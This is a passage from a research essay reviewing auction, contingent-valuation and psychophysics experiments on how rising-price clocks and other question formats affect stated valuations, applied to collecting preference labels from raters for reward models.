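Live answering did help at the beginning. In the first round, the average error was between €12 and €15 in the three sealed versions and between €6 and €10 on the two live clocks. People who bid sealed and then watched a clock caught up quickly, and by the second round they were doing better than the live bidders had in the first.

This delay accounts for much of the benefit of answering live. Over the ten ordinary rounds, errors on the live blind clock were €2.81 smaller than with a sealed bid followed by a blind clock. When Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch shifted the comparison by one round, because nobody has seen the clock before placing their first sealed bid, the difference shrank to €0.71 and was no longer significant. With visible exits, the same shift reduced the difference from €3.71 to €1.22, which was still significant.

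Whether the first round matters depends on how a developer employs raters. A person who answers a single survey question has no second round, so a live clock may be worth the extra time, but raters who judge hundreds of pairs can learn the procedure in a few practice rounds. These could be auctions for cash prizes of known value, which make mistakes easy to see.

The clock also changed the direction of the errors. At first, people bid too little in every version. In the plain sealed auction they then began to bid too much, and eventually about 40 per cent of bids were more than €1 above the bidder's value. That share stayed below 20 per cent in the other four versions. By the tenth round, overbidding was three times as common as underbidding in the plain sealed auction, while underbidding was about twice as common as overbidding when a blind clock followed the sealed bid.

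Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch fitted statistical models to the bids to find out why. Bids in the plain sealed auction looked most like those of someone who weighs all possible bids at once. Bids in all four versions with a clock, even those with sealed bids, looked like those of someone who starts low and repeatedly considers going one step higher. The benefit of one more step shrinks as the price approaches the bidder's value, so a person whose choices are slightly noisy tends to stop a little short, which is a milder form of the early-exit bias.

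The models also suggest why some people stay in too long. Once the price has passed a bidder's value, the remaining rivals are likely to leave soon, so staying becomes riskier with every step. The bidders did not seem to account for this, and behaved as if the chance of winning at the next price was still as low as it had looked at the start.

The differences between the versions shrank with experience. By the last four of the twenty rounds, the difference between the plain sealed bid and the live full clock was only marginally significant (p = 0.064). Everyone played ten ordinary rounds before the rounds with the secret extra amount, and in those later rounds the live clocks had no advantage even at the start. Li's groups still differed significantly at that stage, so the two experiments gave different results on how long the clock's advantage lasts.

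The size of the payoffs may affect bidding less in clock auctions than in sealed-bid auctions. Zhang cites two experiments that varied how much people stood to lose by departing from the dominant strategy. Georganas, Levin and McGee (2017) found that this changed sealed bids sharply, while McGee and Levin (2019) found that similar changes had little effect in clock auctions. That would be useful to a developer, because a rater who misreports the value of a 35-cent swap loses only a fraction of a cent. But both experiments had far more at stake, so it is uncertain whether people would still answer accurately on a clock when they have almost nothing to lose.

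### Neighbouring bids, feedback or obvious dominance

Zhang's idea that people compare neighbouring bids can explain why watching a clock after a sealed bid helps, because the clock draws attention to those comparisons. Suppose someone with a value of $70 bids $73 and then watches the price pass $70, $71 and $72. At each price, they can see what would have happened if they had bid a dollar less. This account also predicts the one-round delay, because bidders make their first bid before seeing the clock. Obvious dominance alone does not explain why the clock helps, because the bidder's decision is the same as in the plain sealed auction.

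Zhang acknowledges that learning from feedback would produce the same pattern, since people who see their bid lead to a loss may be more careful next time. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch favour an explanation of this kind. They think people do not look for dominant strategies, and so have to discover them from the way the results are presented. Neighbouring comparisons also do not explain why it helps to see rivals leave, or why errors go in one direction more than the other.

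Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2023) told some bidders in a sealed second-price auction that the other bids set a price, and that their own bid only determined whether they bought at that price. This description makes it almost obvious why bidding truthfully is best, but with five bidders it made no difference to how often people did so. This suggests that better instructions alone would probably not do much to help a developer get accurate sealed numbers.

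Yes-or-no questions alone may not be enough either. Harstad (2000) gave bidders a list of prices, asked them to mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable, and treated the highest acceptable price as a sealed bid. This price list contains the same comparisons as a clock, but people underbid and their bids varied greatly. Experience with the list also prepared them less well for an ordinary sealed auction than experience with a clock did.

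Harstad's result casts some doubt on Zhang's proposal to replace the single number in the random-price mechanism with a list of yes-or-no questions. The list shows every comparison between neighbouring prices, but people can fill it in without thinking about each one. A price that rises in front of the bidder may direct attention better. Harstad thought that people learned from clocks partly to consider prices one at a time, but mostly that overbidding leads to losses. People would not learn either very well from a list they fill in once, with no losses to observe.

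Other experiments are more favourable to obvious dominance. Li also had groups of four divide four cash prizes whose values everyone could see. In one version, each person ranked all the prizes, and a computer went through the rankings in order of priority, giving each person their highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, people took turns picking from the remaining prizes. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy, but only taking turns makes the right choice obviously dominant. Groups reached the correct outcome in 64 per cent of games with rankings and 93 per cent with turns. The gap was similar when 404 new people played only once, for prizes twelve times as large (60 and 92 per cent), so experience does not explain it.

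When people pick in turn instead of writing a list, they choose one object at a time, and picking the best one becomes obviously dominant. To separate these two changes, Bó and Hakimov (2024), whose results Zhang reports, also tested a version in which people picked one object at a time but could later lose it to someone with higher priority, so picking the best object was not obviously dominant. Choices were truthful 72 per cent of the time with lists, 75 per cent in this intermediate version and 98 per cent when picks were final. Almost all of the gain came with obvious dominance, but people did not end up with better objects when picks were final than in the intermediate version.

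Obvious dominance therefore seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others. The Berlin auctions are closer to the situation of a rater who faces a rising price, and in those auctions obvious dominance contributed little after the first few rounds.

### Errors over many steps

Splitting a decision into easy steps also gives people more chances to make a mistake. *Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (Brown, Stephenson and Velez, 2024) studied this in a game where two people divide 20 units. Each has an ideal amount and loses a point for every unit above or below it. Both receive 10 unless one wants less than 10 and the other wants more. Then the split moves away from 10 and 10 until one of them reaches their ideal. For example, if the ideals are 5 and 17, the correct split is 5 and 15.

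In the direct version, both people state an amount at the same time, and stating one's ideal amount is a dominant strategy. In the step-by-step version, they first choose whether to go up a unit, go down a unit or stay at 10. If they choose opposite directions, the split moves one unit at a time until somebody stops it. Moving towards one's ideal amount and stopping there is an obviously dominant strategy.

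In the step-by-step version, people made the right choice at 67.8 per cent of the steps, while only 35.3 per cent of the statements in the direct version were truthful. Yet the step-by-step version led to the correct split in 43.8 per cent of cases, compared with 48.7 per cent for the direct version. The difference was not significant, but the simpler decisions did not produce better results.

The number of steps is part of the reason. When the ideals are 4 and 16, each person has to make seven correct decisions in a row: one to start in the right direction, five to continue and one to stop.

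The actual errors were concentrated at the start and the end. People chose correctly at the first step only 56.5 per cent of the time. On the way to their ideal, they correctly continued more than 93 per cent of the time, but when they reached it, they stopped only 61 per cent of the time. If raters behaved the same way on a price clock, they would make fairly few errors in the middle of the run, and the main danger would be staying in after the price had passed their value. That is the opposite of the early-exit bias, so a developer cannot assume which way the errors will go.

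Comparing the final splits is also somewhat unfair to the step-by-step version, because many untruthful statements in the direct version still lead to the correct split. If both ideals are below 10, for instance, any two statements of 10 or less give the correct split. This doesn't help a developer, who wants to know each person's ideal. Brown and colleagues also found that a person's whole series of choices was consistent with their ideal in 45.7 per cent of cases, about ten points more often than people stated their ideal truthfully in the direct version. The true advantage is probably smaller, because some runs ended before the person could make a mistake.

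Feedback before the final decision worked better than separate steps. In another version, people could adjust their statements while watching their partner's current statement and the resulting split. The correct split occurred in 73.6 per cent of cases, and 50.3 per cent of final statements were truthful. Results improved partly because people could respond to a partner, which a lone rater cannot do. A developer could still show the rater what a stated value would mean at different prices and let them revise it before the price is drawn.

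### Language models as bidders

Developers increasingly use language models to judge other models' outputs, so it matters whether a clock helps them too. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid against copies of themselves for prizes worth up to $49. With sealed bids, all four bid too little on average, by $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. People with some experience usually bid too much. On a live blind clock, which hides rivals' exits, the models' average shortfalls were $0.10, $1.20, $0.50 and $0.30 respectively.

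Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, described the sealed auction to models as a clock without changing the bidding procedure. This improved bidding by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku but not by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which already bid close to truthfully in that auction. These are all old models, and Zhu and colleagues chose theirs because they still made enough errors to study. More capable models bid near their values without help. GPT-5-mini, for example, bid almost exactly its value in the sealed auctions. A clock is therefore unlikely to make current models much better at reporting a value they already have.

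### Knowing one's value

Human bidders in all these auctions also started with a value given to them by the experimenter. Induced-value experiments therefore measure errors in turning a value into an answer, but not the errors raters make in forming a value.

How much a clock would help raters depends on whether they err more in judging a swap's value or in turning that judgement into an answer. Suppose the error in judgement has a standard deviation of 10 cents, and answering adds an independent error of 5 cents with a sealed number or 2 cents with a clock. The total error is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 cents, with the sealed number and √(10² + 2²), or 10.2 cents, with the clock. The clock removes more than half of the answering error but only 9 per cent of the total. If the error in judgement were only 2 cents, the totals would be 5.4 and 2.8 cents, so the clock would nearly halve the total error.

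Raters would also find it harder to learn from their mistakes. A bidder who pays $73 for a $70 prize sees a $3 loss on the screen, but a rater who pays 40 cents for a better explanation may never find out that it was worth only 30 cents to them. Raters could learn from practice rounds with cash prizes when to drop out as the price rises, but not how to value an explanation in money.

Knowing a prize's value also protects bidders from the framing effects that would worry a developer most. Someone who knows that a prize pays $70 has no reason to judge its value by a starting price of $50. Experimenters can test whether a rising price changes what people think something is worth only by offering things whose value people have to judge for themselves.

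## Experiments with goods people value for themselves

When the prize is a snack instead of a sum of money, researchers don't know what it is worth to the bidder, so they can't measure errors directly. They can still check whether stated values rise when the good improves, and whether people later buy at the prices they said they would pay. They also look at how much the answers vary, although low variation can have several causes.

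How much people will offer for a real good also depends on where else they can get it. Someone who can buy the same chocolate bar across the street for $1.50 has no reason to offer more, however much they like chocolate. Similarly, a rater might truthfully offer nothing for a much better response if they can get a similar one free from another chatbot.

### The right order but the wrong amounts

Researchers often price real goods with the random-price mechanism, but many people misunderstand it even when the right answer is obvious. Späth (2023) reports in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* that when Bull and colleagues (2019) replicated Cason and Plott's experiment with the $2 card, only 7.9 per cent of people stated the correct price. That was about half the share in the original experiment. Cason and Plott blame misunderstandings of the rules, such as the belief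 that sellers receive their asking price. But in a field experiment in Uganda, Burchardi and colleagues (2021) found that about 86 per cent of bids were rational.

Späth tested whether people's asking prices, even when wrong, rise with the value of the object. Each of 150 people received a virtual object that they could exchange for a fixed sum or offer for sale. They stated an asking price, and the object sold if a random price between 0 and 100 euro cents was at least that high. The object was worth 60 cents for half of the people and 30 cents for the other half. The first group asked for 73 cents on average, and the second asked for 54 cents. Only 13 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second gave an answer that maximised their earnings.

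Späth concludes that the method suits comparisons between goods, even though it measures the value of a single good badly. This only partly supports using it for a reward model that relies on the size of differences, because the method shrank a true difference of 30 cents to 19. The 60-cent object looked worth 1.35 times as much as the 30-cent object, rather than twice as much. If the answers were roughly normally distributed, a random owner of the 60-cent object would also ask for less than a random owner of the 30-cent object about a fifth of the time, putting the objects in the wrong order.

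Mistakes cost these sellers little. Asking 73 cents for the 60-cent object reduced expected earnings by less than a cent, and asking 54 cents for the 30-cent object reduced them by less than three cents. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to answer correctly. This may mean that clearer instructions would help, or only that careful people read more slowly and answer better.

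*The Usefulness of Experimental Auctions* (Umberger and Feuz, 2004) reports a similar pattern with real products. People tasted and bid on closely related products of different quality. Differences between bids on paired samples mainly followed differences in taste ratings, but the general level of prices depended on the number of bidders and on what people had received at the start.

A developer could use this by asking for a price for each response separately and subtracting one from the other, which cancels anything that raises both prices equally. With the clock described earlier, the rater prices the swap from B to A directly, so a shift in the general level of prices also shifts the label. However, subtraction combines the random errors in the two prices.

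### Predicting what people buy

Later purchases test a stated value better than its plausibility does. Clithero, Lee and Tasoff (2021), in *Supervised Machine Learning for Eliciting Individual Demand*, gave 55 people who had not eaten for three hours three tasks involving 20 snacks and drinks. First, they stated a price for each item under the random-price mechanism, on a scale from $0 to $5.75 in 25-cent steps. Next, they saw all 190 possible pairs and picked the item they would rather eat. Finally, they made 80 decisions about whether to buy an item at a given price. The researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision per person, so any answer could take effect.

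The stated prices were a little too low. When the price in the last task equalled a person's stated price, they bought 62 per cent of the time, whereas someone who was indifferent would presumably buy about half the time. The bias was probably less than 25 cents, one step of the scale, because adding that much to every stated price made the predictions worse. The buying task always came last, so people may also have been hungrier by then, but Clithero and colleagues found no robust evidence of this.

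Another of their explanations is that people bargain out of habit and state less than they would pay. The same habit would explain why Späth's sellers asked for too much. If so, averaging a buying price and a selling price would cancel some of the bias, but neither experiment measured both for the same person. Clithero and colleagues cite four earlier studies in which buyers understated what they would pay, but also two in which they overstated it.

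The researchers first predicted a purchase whenever the price was below the stated one. They then trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on up to 3,960 of the purchase decisions and tested them on the remaining 440. The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, which is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.247 for always predicting the average purchase rate.

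| Information about preferences | Same people and items | New people | New items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated price, taken literally | 0.147 | – | – |
| Stated prices, with a model | 0.101 | 0.134 | 0.125 |
| Choices between items, with a model | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.114 |
| Both, with a model | 0.089 | 0.119 | 0.097 |

Choices between items predicted purchases as accurately as stated prices did, even though the choices didn't involve money. The purchase decisions linked these preferences to prices. If someone prefers a granola bar to a juice and buys the juice at $1.25, they will probably buy the granola bar at $1.25 too. Both methods took about the same total time, with 7 minutes 40 seconds for the 190 choices and 7 minutes 10 seconds for the 20 stated prices, including instructions.

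A quarter of the prices were set at exactly the stated value, where the literal rule can only guess, and these cases account for roughly 40 per cent of its error. Even a simple logistic model that used the item's stated price reduced the error to 0.112, about three quarters of the improvement that the random forest achieved with all the stated prices. Most of the gain therefore came from treating the stated price as a noisy, biased clue instead of an exact limit. A developer could treat exit prices from a clock in the same way.

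The models needed purchase data, which developers of reward models rarely have. The full training set contained 72 decisions per person, but the random forest based on choices beat the literal rule with fewer than 1,000 decisions in total, or about 18 per person. Predictions based on choices also lost more accuracy than those based on stated prices when they were made for people outside the training data. A starving person and a full person can rank the snacks identically, and only their stated prices directly reveal the difference between them.

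For reward models, these results favour mixing methods over replacing comparisons with prices. A developer could collect many ordinary comparisons and add some yes-or-no questions at a single price to fix the scale. The purchase task used by Clithero and colleagues would be a good way to test a rising price, which they did not do. If raters later accept swaps at their exit price much more than half the time, the rising price is making them leave too early.

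### Ascending auctions against sealed bids

Few experiments compare a rising price with sealed bids for real goods. Rutström (1998) compared the two in the laboratory and found that ascending (English) auctions produced lower bids than sealed second-price auctions, after controlling for bidders' social and economic characteristics. The ascending auctions also had significantly less variation in bids that those characteristics did not explain.

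Feldkamp, Lusk and Schroeder, in *Experimental auction procedure*, compared four formats with products of different quality. The sealed second-price auction gave the highest values, especially in later rounds. The random nth-price auction gave the lowest. In that format, the experimenter draws a number n, and everyone who bid more than the nth-highest bid buys at that price. The English auction and the random-price mechanism fell in between.

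The lower bids in English auctions are consistent with the experiments with cash prizes, in which people bid above their values in sealed second-price auctions but dropped out of ascending auctions near their values. If sealed bids for real goods are also too high, the ascending auction measures people's values more accurately here too. But von Wangenheim's model of loss aversion also predicts higher sealed bids for many bidders, because they become attached to an object they expect to win. In that case, the auction format partly changes how much bidders value the object, so the lower bid is not necessarily more accurate.

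The result for the random-price mechanism matters more for a lone rater. A rater without rivals would not take part in a sealed second-price auction, so the realistic alternative to a rising-price clock is to state a single number, which is then compared with a random price. In Feldkamp and colleagues' ranking, this method elicited lower values than the second-price auction.

In a more recent experiment in Mali, Dillon and Tomaselli (2025, *Licensed to Deal*) had farm-supply dealers bid for licences to sell at one-day village fairs. Each auction offered two licences to between eight and ten dealers. In the ascending version, an auctioneer raised the price until two dealers remained, and everyone could see who left. In the two sealed versions, dealers wrote down a bid. The bids set the price in one version, and a random draw set it in the other. Dealers received a report on farmers' demand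 before bidding. The villages were hypothetical in the first round, but the second round, nine months later, used real villages in the area where the dealers worked.

The table gives bids in thousands of CFA francs, including bids of zero. Twenty thousand francs is about $32.

| Villages | Measure | Ascending | Sealed second-price | Sealed, random price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Mean | 13.8 | 23.6 | 19.7 |
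| Hypothetical | Median | 12.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 |
| Hypothetical | Standard deviation | 10.4 | 18.1 | 16.8 |
| Real | Mean | 12.2 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Real | Median | 12.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Real | Standard deviation | 7.2 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

Ascending bids were much lower than sealed bids for hypothetical villages, as in the older experiments, but the means were about the same for real villages. The paper's abstract reports that mean bids were 61 per cent lower in open auctions, but 61 per cent is how much higher the sealed second-price bids were than the ascending bids in the first round. The ascending bids were 38 per cent lower.

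The ascending bids were less spread out in both rounds, and Dillon and Tomaselli take this as a sign that they were closer to what dealers would really pay. Part of the difference, however, comes from how an ascending auction works. The researchers used the last price each dealer accepted. For the two winners, this is the price at which the auction stopped, which may be far below their limit. The sealed bids for real villages had a standard deviation about equal to their mean, as in an exponential distribution. If nine people's values follow that distribution and we replace the two highest with the third-highest, the standard deviation falls by 40 per cent with no change in behaviour. The observed difference in the second round was 34 to 39 per cent.

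The same replacement would lower the mean by 22 per cent, so it can't explain the whole difference. The ascending mean was 41 per cent below the sealed second-price mean for hypothetical villages, and slightly above it for real ones. The pricing rules may have contributed, because both winners in the sealed second-price version paid the lower of the two winning bids, which gave dealers a reason to bid less than the good was worth to them.

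Dealers also watched each other leave. Because a licence's value depends partly on demand common to all dealers, a rival's exit can be informative, but Dillon and Tomaselli also consider herding a likely explanation. Copying makes answers agree without making them more accurate, and it reduces the benefit of asking more people. If the errors of ten raters have a correlation of 0.3, their average is only about as accurate as the average of 2.7 independent raters.

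Familiarity with the good seems to have affected the spread of answers about as much as the format did. In all three formats, the standard deviation was roughly a third lower for real villages than for hypothetical ones. This comparison is less reliable than the one between formats because the two rounds took place at different times with partly different dealers. Still, it suggests that choosing raters who know the subject could reduce the spread of answers as much as changing the question format would.

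Real payment made an even larger difference. Dealers in the first two rounds received about a day's wage regardless of their bids, and nobody paid for a licence. In a third round, winners of sealed second-price auctions had to pay. Average bids fell to between a fifth and two fifths of their earlier level, depending on how the researchers treated bids of zero, and 51 per cent of all bids were zero. The many zeros suggest that payment also changed which licences people wanted at all, in which case rescaling each person's answers would not correct unpaid bids.

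Dillon and Tomaselli argue that ascending auctions are preferable because their lower bids are more realistic. But they tested real payment only with sealed bids, and any format that lowers inflated bids would look more realistic by this measure. In all three experiments, people who faced a rising price also bid against rivals, so none of them shows what a person would do alone with a rising price and a good of uncertain value.

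### How the range of prices moves the answers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed that even an irrelevant number can affect what people offer to pay. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price formed from the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, even though the random-price mechanism required them to buy if the price drawn was no higher than the one they had stated. Some later replications found much weaker effects.

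A rater is more likely to be influenced by the prices in the question itself, because those might reflect what the good is worth. Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023), in *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data*, tested this with 5,028 Facebook users, who could sell the researchers access to their posts, likes, list of friends and other data. Participants filled in a price list, then could enter any amount. For some, the listed prices ran from $0 to $50, and for others from $50 to $100. The researchers also varied whether the default answer was to share the data, not to share it, or neither.

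The low price range reduced the amounts people asked for by 37 to 53 per cent, depending on how the researchers capped very high answers. With a cap of $100, the average reduction was $16.20. By comparison, the difference in median value between the two most valued kinds of data was $8.90. The default had a smaller effect than the price range, as people asked for 14 to 21 per cent more when the default was not to share than when it was to share.

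These effects occurred even though the price list rewarded truthful answers. Harstad's price lists had already produced low and variable bids for prizes of known value, but the correct answer for those prizes did not depend on the list. Facebook users had to work out what their data were worth to them, and the range of prices apparently influenced the value they settled on.

The price range shifted different people's answers in different directions. Answers bunched near the ends of whichever range people saw. The low range also increased the share who gave extremely high values, such as refusing to sell at any price, from 15.5 to 21.2 per cent. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that low prices reduced some people's valuations but provoked a backlash in others.

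People who valued their data less also tended to respond more strongly to the range and the default. They were on average younger, poorer and less educated, and more likely to click on advertisements. Subtracting the same correction from everyone's answers would therefore correct some groups too much and others too little. If raters differ in the same way in how strongly they react to prices, the starting price would also affect whose preferences count for more in the reward model.

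Unlike these price lists, a clock shows the rater one price at a time and need not reveal where the prices end, which might weaken the influence of the upper limit. The rater still sees the starting price, however, and it has to be low because a clock can't measure a value below its first price. Comparing clocks with different starting prices would measure the starting price's influence only for swaps worth more than the higher start, because raters would leave that clock at once on swaps worth less.

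## Surveys and perception tests that raise a level step by step

Most raters earn a flat fee and buy nothing, so a rising-price clock would probably be, for them, a series of questions whose answers don't affect their pay. Economists have long asked such questions in surveys about scenery and wildlife. Perception researchers have used similar series since the nineteenth century to find the faintest light or tone a person notices.

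### Bidding games and the first price

Contingent valuation is a survey method in which people state what they would pay for something no market sells, such as a clean river. In the 1980s its most common format was the bidding game. An interviewer names a price. If the respondent would pay it, the interviewer raises the price until the respondent refuses. If not, the interviewer lowers it until the respondent accepts.

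In a bidding game, the first price should not affect the final answer. Boyle, Bishop and Welsh tested this in *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games* (1984; journal version 1985) by drawing first prices at random and fitting a straight line to the final answers. They also analysed another team's survey of divers. One group of deer hunters could actually buy the permit they were bidding on.

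| What people valued | Interviews | First prices | Change in final answer per extra $1 in first price |
|---|---|---|---|
| River scenery, unpaid | 188 | $10 to $120 | +$0.32 |
| Diving trips, unpaid | 126 | $20 to $400 | +$0.41 |
| Deer hunt, unpaid | 69 | $0 to $500 | +$0.15 |
| Deer hunt, real permits | 68 | $0 to $500 | −$0.03 (not significant) |

For the river, the fitted line predicts a final answer of about $14 for people who started at $20 and about $39 for those who started at $100. Boyle and colleagues cite an earlier study of air visibility in which the final answer rose 60 cents for each extra dollar in the starting price. Several other studies found no effect, but they tried only two or three starting prices or a narrow range of them.

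Starting point bias has two usual explanations, which Samples (1985), in *Starting Point Bias in Bidding Games*, calls exasperation and information. Respondents who start far from their value may tire and stop early, or they may take the first price as a hint about what is reasonable. Boyle and colleagues favour the information explanation because, in their experience, people who want to finish name the most they would pay, so they have no need to give a false answer.

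Chance could also produce part of the effect. The noisy rater described earlier judges every price afresh and values a swap at 10.5 cents. This rater's average label is 7.8 cents when the price rises from 1 cent and, by symmetry, 13.2 cents when it falls from 20 cents. The label thus rises by about 28 cents for every extra dollar in the first price, which is close to the effect on the river. This happens even though the first price doesn't influence the rater's judgments and the rater never gets bored.

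More recent evidence suggests that chance is not the whole explanation. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked people in Spain to choose between their current life and one with perfect health but less to spend. The first question cut their spending by 12.5, 25 or 50 per cent, at random. A second question raised or lowered the cut depending on the first answer, and then people stated the largest cut they would accept. Raising the first cut raised this final figure by 30 to 42 per cent of the increase, depending on the statistical model. The second cut had no clear effect. Because people could state any number at the end, a slip on an earlier question did not force them to give a wrong final figure. However, Burone and Leitner asked people to explain or correct figures that contradicted their earlier answers, which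 may have pulled some figures towards the cuts in the earlier questions. The main result held with the original figures, but fewer effects were statistically significant.

The starting level affected some people more than others. Among people without a university degree who found the scenario hard to imagine, starting at 50 per cent instead of 25 raised the stated value by 16 percentage points, compared with about 4 points among otherwise similar people with a degree. A single correction would therefore not suit every rater, as with the price lists for personal data.

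Real payment removed the effect in the deer hunt, and the data are precise enough to rule out an effect of more than about 2 cents per dollar. Boyle and colleagues suggest that mistakes cost more when the money is real. But irrelevant numbers and price ranges have shifted answers in other experiments with real payment, so payment does not reliably prevent such shifts. Hunters may also have had a better idea of what a day's hunting was worth to them than Facebook users had of what their data was worth.

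Letting people choose their own starting point doesn't fully solve the problem either. In another version of the deer study, hunters named their own first bid and the interviewer then tried to raise it. The interviewer's attempts raised the average bid significantly more when the money was hypothetical than when it was real. Boyle and colleagues concluded that repeated bidding might not be worth the trouble and expense.

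### From one price to two

Bishop and Heberlein introduced a simpler question in 1979. Each respondent sees one randomly assigned price and answers yes or no, and the researcher combines the answers of many people. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation with a textbook example about buying farmland to restore wetlands. The share of yes answers falls from 91 per cent at $5 to 2 per cent at $50. A logistic curve fitted to these answers crosses 50 per cent at $20, the estimated median value.

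Surveys often present the question as a vote on a policy that would raise everyone's taxes by the stated amount. If respondents believe that the result could affect the decision and that they would have to pay, they have no reason to vote against their real preference. The same argument applies to a clock with one step, and in both cases it fails for the same reason when the rater is paid a flat fee.

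A single answer contains little information, and real data are much less orderly than the wetland example. Whitehead and colleagues examined 120 data sets from 51 articles. In 22 per cent of the comparisons between prices, the share of yes answers rose when the price rose. With only about 70 people at each price, some of this is sampling error. At or near the top price, an average of 23 per cent still said yes, so the researchers could not tell how high the highest values were. In about a sixth of the data sets, a standard method gave a negative average value for the good.

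Asking about a second price gives more information per person. *Statistical Efficiency of Double-Bounded Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation* (Hanemann, Loomis and Kanninen, 1991) analyses a design in which people who accept the first price are then asked about a higher one, and people who refuse it are asked about a lower one. The paper proves that this is more efficient in large samples than asking once. The gain depends on the first price. Suppose people's values follow a logistic curve. If half of them would accept the first price, a follow-up adds at most 25 per cent more information about the average value. If only a tenth would accept it, asking those who refuse about the median price triples the information. A second question is therefore most useful when the developer has little idea what first price to choose.

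This calculation assumes that the same value lies behind both answers. In *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire*, Cameron and Quiggin (1994) found that the values implied by the first and second answers were highly correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical could severely distort the estimates. In the Spanish data, only about half of the 1,184 people gave three consistent answers, and nearly a third stated a number outside the limits set by their own two yes-or-no answers. On a clock, a rater who drops out has no chance to contradict an earlier answer, so similar instability would remain hidden.

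As with bisection, a follow-up question gives raters a reason to refuse early prices when payment is real. Suppose a swap is worth 35 cents to a rater, the first price is 30 cents, and the second is 40 cents after a yes or 20 cents after a no. A coin toss decides which of the two answers the developer carries out. A truthful rater accepts 30 and refuses 40, which gains 5 cents if the first answer counts and nothing if the second does, an average of 2.5 cents. A rater who refuses 30 and accepts 20 gains 7.5 cents on average.

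Whitehead and colleagues point to an alternative in which each person answers a series of yes-or-no questions about different versions of a policy, with costs that do not depend on earlier answers. The theory they cite shows that answering truthfully is in people's interest if they treat the questions as independent. In one study, a series of questions showed that people would pay more for a larger improvement, which single questions had failed to show because their estimates were less precise. This format would suit raters, who judge many pairs anyway. A developer could show one random price with each pair and ask no follow-up question about it.

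### Saying yes and not paying

Some respondents say yes out of politeness or because it is easier than thinking about the price. Burone and Leitner started one group at 50 per cent, and 55 per cent of those who gave a usable answer accepted that cut. But when people in this group later stated a number, the median was only about 40 per cent. The two samples differ slightly, and people may have learned something between the questions, but yes-saying would produce a gap in this direction. On a rising-price clock, yes-saying would keep raters in too long, which might hide some of the early exits caused by chance.

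Open-ended questions avoid both the hint and the invitation to say yes, but they are harder to answer. Bateman and colleagues (1995) compared them with bidding games and single yes-or-no questions, and concluded that the uncertainty they cause is a major concern. For consumer goods, asking about price directly seems to work fairly well. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 115 results from 47 papers comparing hypothetical with real values. Indirect methods overstated real values by 10 percentage points more than direct questions did, according to *Quick but not dirty*, published by Schmidt's institute. Asking for a number and asking about a rising price are both direct methods, so this result does not favour either.

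Hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay, is often large. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, an analysis of 462 observations from 87 studies, found that people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of two. In an earlier analysis of 28 studies, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues found a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of 1.35, although some ratios were much higher.

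Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, analysed 131 studies and found that, with other factors held constant, auctions did little to reduce hypothetical bias compared with referendum votes. This is a serious problem for an unpaid clock, whose main attraction is its auction rule. The bias did fall when researchers warned people beforehand that respondents tend to overstate, told them that their answers might have consequences, or asked afterwards how certain they were.

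A developer could use all three techniques with raters at almost no cost. The developer could truthfully tell raters that their answers have consequences, since the answers train a model. But stressing this also reminds raters who want to steer the model that they can.

Overstated values could harm a reward model if the overstatement varies with the size of the value. Doubling every value would do no harm, because rescaling would undo it. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for higher-valued products. If the same happened with responses, unpaid clocks would exaggerate large improvements relative to small ones, and rescaling the labels would not correct this.

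### Habit and anticipation in the method of limits

Perception researchers can study the effects of step-by-step questioning in detail because they ask about lights and tones whose strength they control exactly. The method of limits combines rising runs, which brighten a light until the observer sees it, with falling runs, which dim it until the observer can no longer see it. In an example from Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein's *Psychophysical Methods*, with three runs of each kind, the answers change at an average level of 4.8 in the rising runs and 3.2 in the falling ones. The estimated threshold is the midpoint, 4.0.

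The method has two well-known errors. In habituation, an observer keeps giving the same answer out of habit after it has stopped being true. In expectation, an observer who knows that a change is coming reports it too soon. On a price clock, habituation would make raters leave too late and expectation would make them leave too early. In *Classical Psychophysical Methods*, Tan and Pizlo (2005) trace both errors to the observer's knowledge of which way the level is moving.

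Researchers used to diagnose errors of habituation and expectation by comparing thresholds from rising and falling runs. They took higher thresholds in rising runs, as in Ehrenstein and Ehrenstein's example, as a sign of habituation, and lower ones as a sign of expectation. The inference to expectation is unreliable, because Herrick showed that chance alone also lowers thresholds in rising runs. Higher thresholds in rising runs are better evidence of habituation, since habituation has to be strong enough to outweigh the effect of chance.

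If the price rises by itself, reaction time can look like habit. *The stabilization of visibility for sequentially presented, low-contrast objects* avoids having observers answer in the middle of a run because their decision and response times vary, which makes the moment of change uncertain. If a price rises by a cent every half second, a rater who takes a second to press the button leaves 2 cents late. That error is small for a $70 prize but large for a 10-cent swap. Raising the price more slowly would reduce it.

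Occasional lapses are also normal. In an example experiment in Treutwein's *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, the estimated lapse rate was 2.4 per cent, even for stimuli far above the threshold. If raters lapse about as often, the 2 per cent slip rate assumed earlier for the clock is realistic.

### What a price clock could borrow

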